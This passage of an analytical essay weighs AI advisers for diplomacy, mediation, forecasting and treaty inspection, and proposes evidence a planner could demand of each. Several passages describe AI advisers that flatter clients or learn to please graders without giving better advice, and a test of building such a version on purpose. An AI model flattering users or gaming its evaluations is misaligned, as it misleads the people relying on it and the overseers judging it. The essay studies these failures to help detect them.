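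Advisers could also cause conflict by flattering their clients, which would leave each side too optimistic about its chance of winning. Suppose the parties are disputing something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a fight, and fighting costs each side 15. Fighting is worth 35 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 35. If each adviser tells its client that it has a 70 percent chance of winning, fighting seems to be worth 55 to each, and no split of 100 gives both sides 55. Dai raises a related concern, that AI systems could give very different answers to different people.

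The agreements that AI mediators help write may look sound for years because nothing tests them. If a serious temptation to cheat arises in 5 percent of years, a treaty that would collapse at the first such temptation still has about a 60 percent chance of surviving a decade. During that time, its apparent success could persuade both sides to drop other precautions.

Tools that score well without giving good advice would also undermine the argument about timing. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want protective tools to arrive before the capabilities they guard against, so a planner has to compare progress in both. Coding tests are fairly hard to fake, but advice is judged largely by ratings, which can rise even when the advice doesn't improve. Suppose coding and advice scores start level and both rise 20 points a year, but half the rise in advice scores comes from better presentation. After three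 years the scores will still match, but the advice will really be 30 points behind. A government might then allow faster AI development because it believed its AI advisers were keeping up.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend creating benchmarks for skills such as negotiation, partly because developers treat benchmarks as targets and improve those skills faster. Treating a benchmark as a target also invites Goodhart's law. They rightly ask for "robust" evaluation schemes, but a hastily made benchmark based on agreement rates could speed up progress on the wrong skill.

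### The cost of refusing useful tools

People who give strategic advice are also judged by weak proxies. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by practitioners who build AI intelligence programmes, says that intelligence organizations measure their output by finished reports. These reports usually leave out the alternative explanations an analyst considered and the doubts about sources. Mediators can similarly earn credit for a signed agreement whether or not it lasts.

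The Cipher Brief's further claim, that AI makes analytic accuracy measurable for the first time, is an exaggeration. Institutions can score human judgment, though they often don't. A US intelligence research agency scored human forecasters from 2011 to 2015. RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, ran a public forecasting platform with several thousand participants from 2024 to 2026. RAND's forecasting service also gives clients accuracy scores and measures of bias and calibration.

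Christiano says that existing institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* restates his argument as depending on this tendency being much stronger in machine learning than in people and human institutions. It may be stronger because a model in training is optimized far more heavily than an analyst who gets an annual review. Another reason is that a popular model's blind spot could affect every desk in several governments, while an analyst's affects only one. On the other hand, AI advisers are easier to test. A ministry can give one the same case a hundred times and change a single fact each time, which would be impractical with a human analyst.

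Refusing an imperfect tool is therefore sometimes the worse choice. Suppose the ministry's own staff choose the better of two options 55 percent of the time and a capable AI adviser would do so 70 percent of the time. If a hollow adviser is no better than a coin flip, the ministry should follow the AI when it is more than 25 percent sure that the adviser is capable, because

0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 50 = 55.

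Even the weak test is enough to justify using the adviser here. But hollow advice can be worse than a coin flip, as it was for the consultants whom GPT-4 led away from the right answer. If following hollow advice succeeds only 40 percent of the time, the ministry needs to be 50 percent sure that the advice isn't hollow. If it succeeds only 10 percent of the time, perhaps because the government has given up its other safeguards, the ministry needs to be 75 percent sure, and the weak test can't provide that much confidence.

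Despite his doubts, Dai thinks good strategic advice could be extremely valuable. He calls people "really terrible at strategy" and says good advice would help a lot during the most dangerous period if a pause in AI development is impossible. He still prefers a pause, partly because it would give researchers time to make AI competent at strategy and philosophy.

### Markets, general ability and forecasting records

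One reply to the critics is that buyers will drop advisers that don't work, which is plausible where buyers see results quickly. In late October 2026 the US firm Redpoint Advisors launched Rift, a tool that estimates the risk of conflict and protest in a given country, according to Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive* (2026). Protests are common enough that customers can learn fairly soon whether forecasts of them are any good. Coups are much rarer. If 50 countries each have a 2 percent chance of a coup this year, a vendor that always predicts no coup has a 36 percent chance of being right about all 50.

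Customers may also lack the records they need to check a company's forecasting claims. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) examines whether a company exaggerated its ability to predict global events. Dated forecasts, scored against what happened, would do much to answer that question.

A comment under *Decoupling deliberation from competition* roughly estimates an answer to the broader question of how much of the future's potential value people might lose by reasoning badly. The commenter guesses 10 percent from easy failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 percent from hard ones. Competition might halve the loss from easy failures but would leave most of the loss from hard ones, so about 15 of the 20 points would remain. These are guesses, and the person who asked the question thought the loss could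 easily exceed 50 percent. Still, competition probably corrects obvious mistakes better than subtle ones.

Another reply is that more intelligent models will be better at everything, including strategy. There is some evidence for this, since general models with no special training already forecast about as well as strong human forecasters, though Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models did worse on some long-range forecasts. Dai also points out that strategic thinking may not have to wait for experiments, as science does, so AI could speed it up more. But experiments also correct mistakes, and strategic thinking done without them can go wrong quickly.

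Greater ability also helps a model learn what its graders like. If more capable systems without good judgment pass the strong test 60 percent of the time, passing it is no better evidence of good judgment than passing the weak one. Better graders could offset this, but only if they improve at judging the points on which the adviser misleads them.

The remaining reply is that success in forecasting will carry over to advice. Forethought hopes that a good record on the parts of a scenario that can be checked could justify some trust in the rest. RAND's method of breaking large questions into smaller ones shows how this might work, and where it can fail. In its example, RAND starts with how to position NATO forces in Poland, turns that into the chance that Russia will invade Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania by 2027, and then considers how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces after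 any end to the fighting in Ukraine.

Suppose a model gives a 50 percent chance that Russia rebuilds its military in time and a 10 percent chance that it then invades, for a combined risk of 5 percent. Scores on many similar questions could show that the model's estimates of military rebuilding are excellent. But if the chance of invasion after rebuilding is really 40 percent, the combined risk is 20 percent, and the scores on rebuilding would not reveal the error. A forecasting record supports advice only as far as it covers the assumptions that matter, and assumptions about a rival's intentions usually have the fewest past cases to check against.

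### What a planner could ask for

Because the proposed tools differ in how easily anyone can check them, a planner should ask for different evidence for each.

| Proposed use | Evidence to ask for | Where a hollow system would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Dated forecasts at several horizons, which outsiders have scored | It can't rewrite a saved forecast after the event |
| Strategic advice | Probabilities for the assumptions behind each recommendation, and answers to the same case with a decisive fact changed | Generic advice stays the same when it should change |
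| Mediation | The state of earlier settlements months later, starting with ordinary disputes | Broken agreements count against it |
| Treaty inspection | The share of staged violations it detects, with cases that the developer did not design | Reassuring reports miss them |

Treaty inspection is probably the easiest of these to test, because a government can deliberately hide a violation and see whether the system finds it. Real violators may hide things better than the testers do, so a high detection rate is more convincing if several teams have tried to fool the system.

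For any of these tools, the planner should also ask how often a hollow system would pass its tests. A developer could estimate this by training a second version only to please graders and giving both versions the same tests, much as Liang and colleagues did with shopping advice. As with planted errors, a deliberately hollow version might be easier to catch than one that became hollow by accident, so the estimate is likely to be too low.

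The ministry's staff should write down their judgments before they see the model's. This gives the planner an independent view and a record of how well people do without the tool, which is the fair standard for judging it. It also keeps staff in practice. A government whose diplomats can no longer prepare a position themselves has no fallback if the tool's judgment turns out to be poor. What will happen to human judgment and negotiating experience as AI becomes part of the work is a question for the AI Negotiation Forum, an online meeting for practitioners planned for January 2027.

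The planner can then decide how much to rely on a model based on the stakes. A scenario tool with no proven accuracy can still suggest possibilities that the staff missed, and a bad suggestion does little harm if they check it. Giving up a weapons programme because a model predicts that the other side will comply requires much stronger evidence, since the government may not be able to reverse the decision.

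Most of this evidence takes years to collect, so there is good reason to start early. Forethought suggests building components and a track record now, while waiting for the technology to improve. That record would mainly show how far to trust a developer's methods, so before relying on a newer model, a planner would still need to test it on recent, unseen questions.
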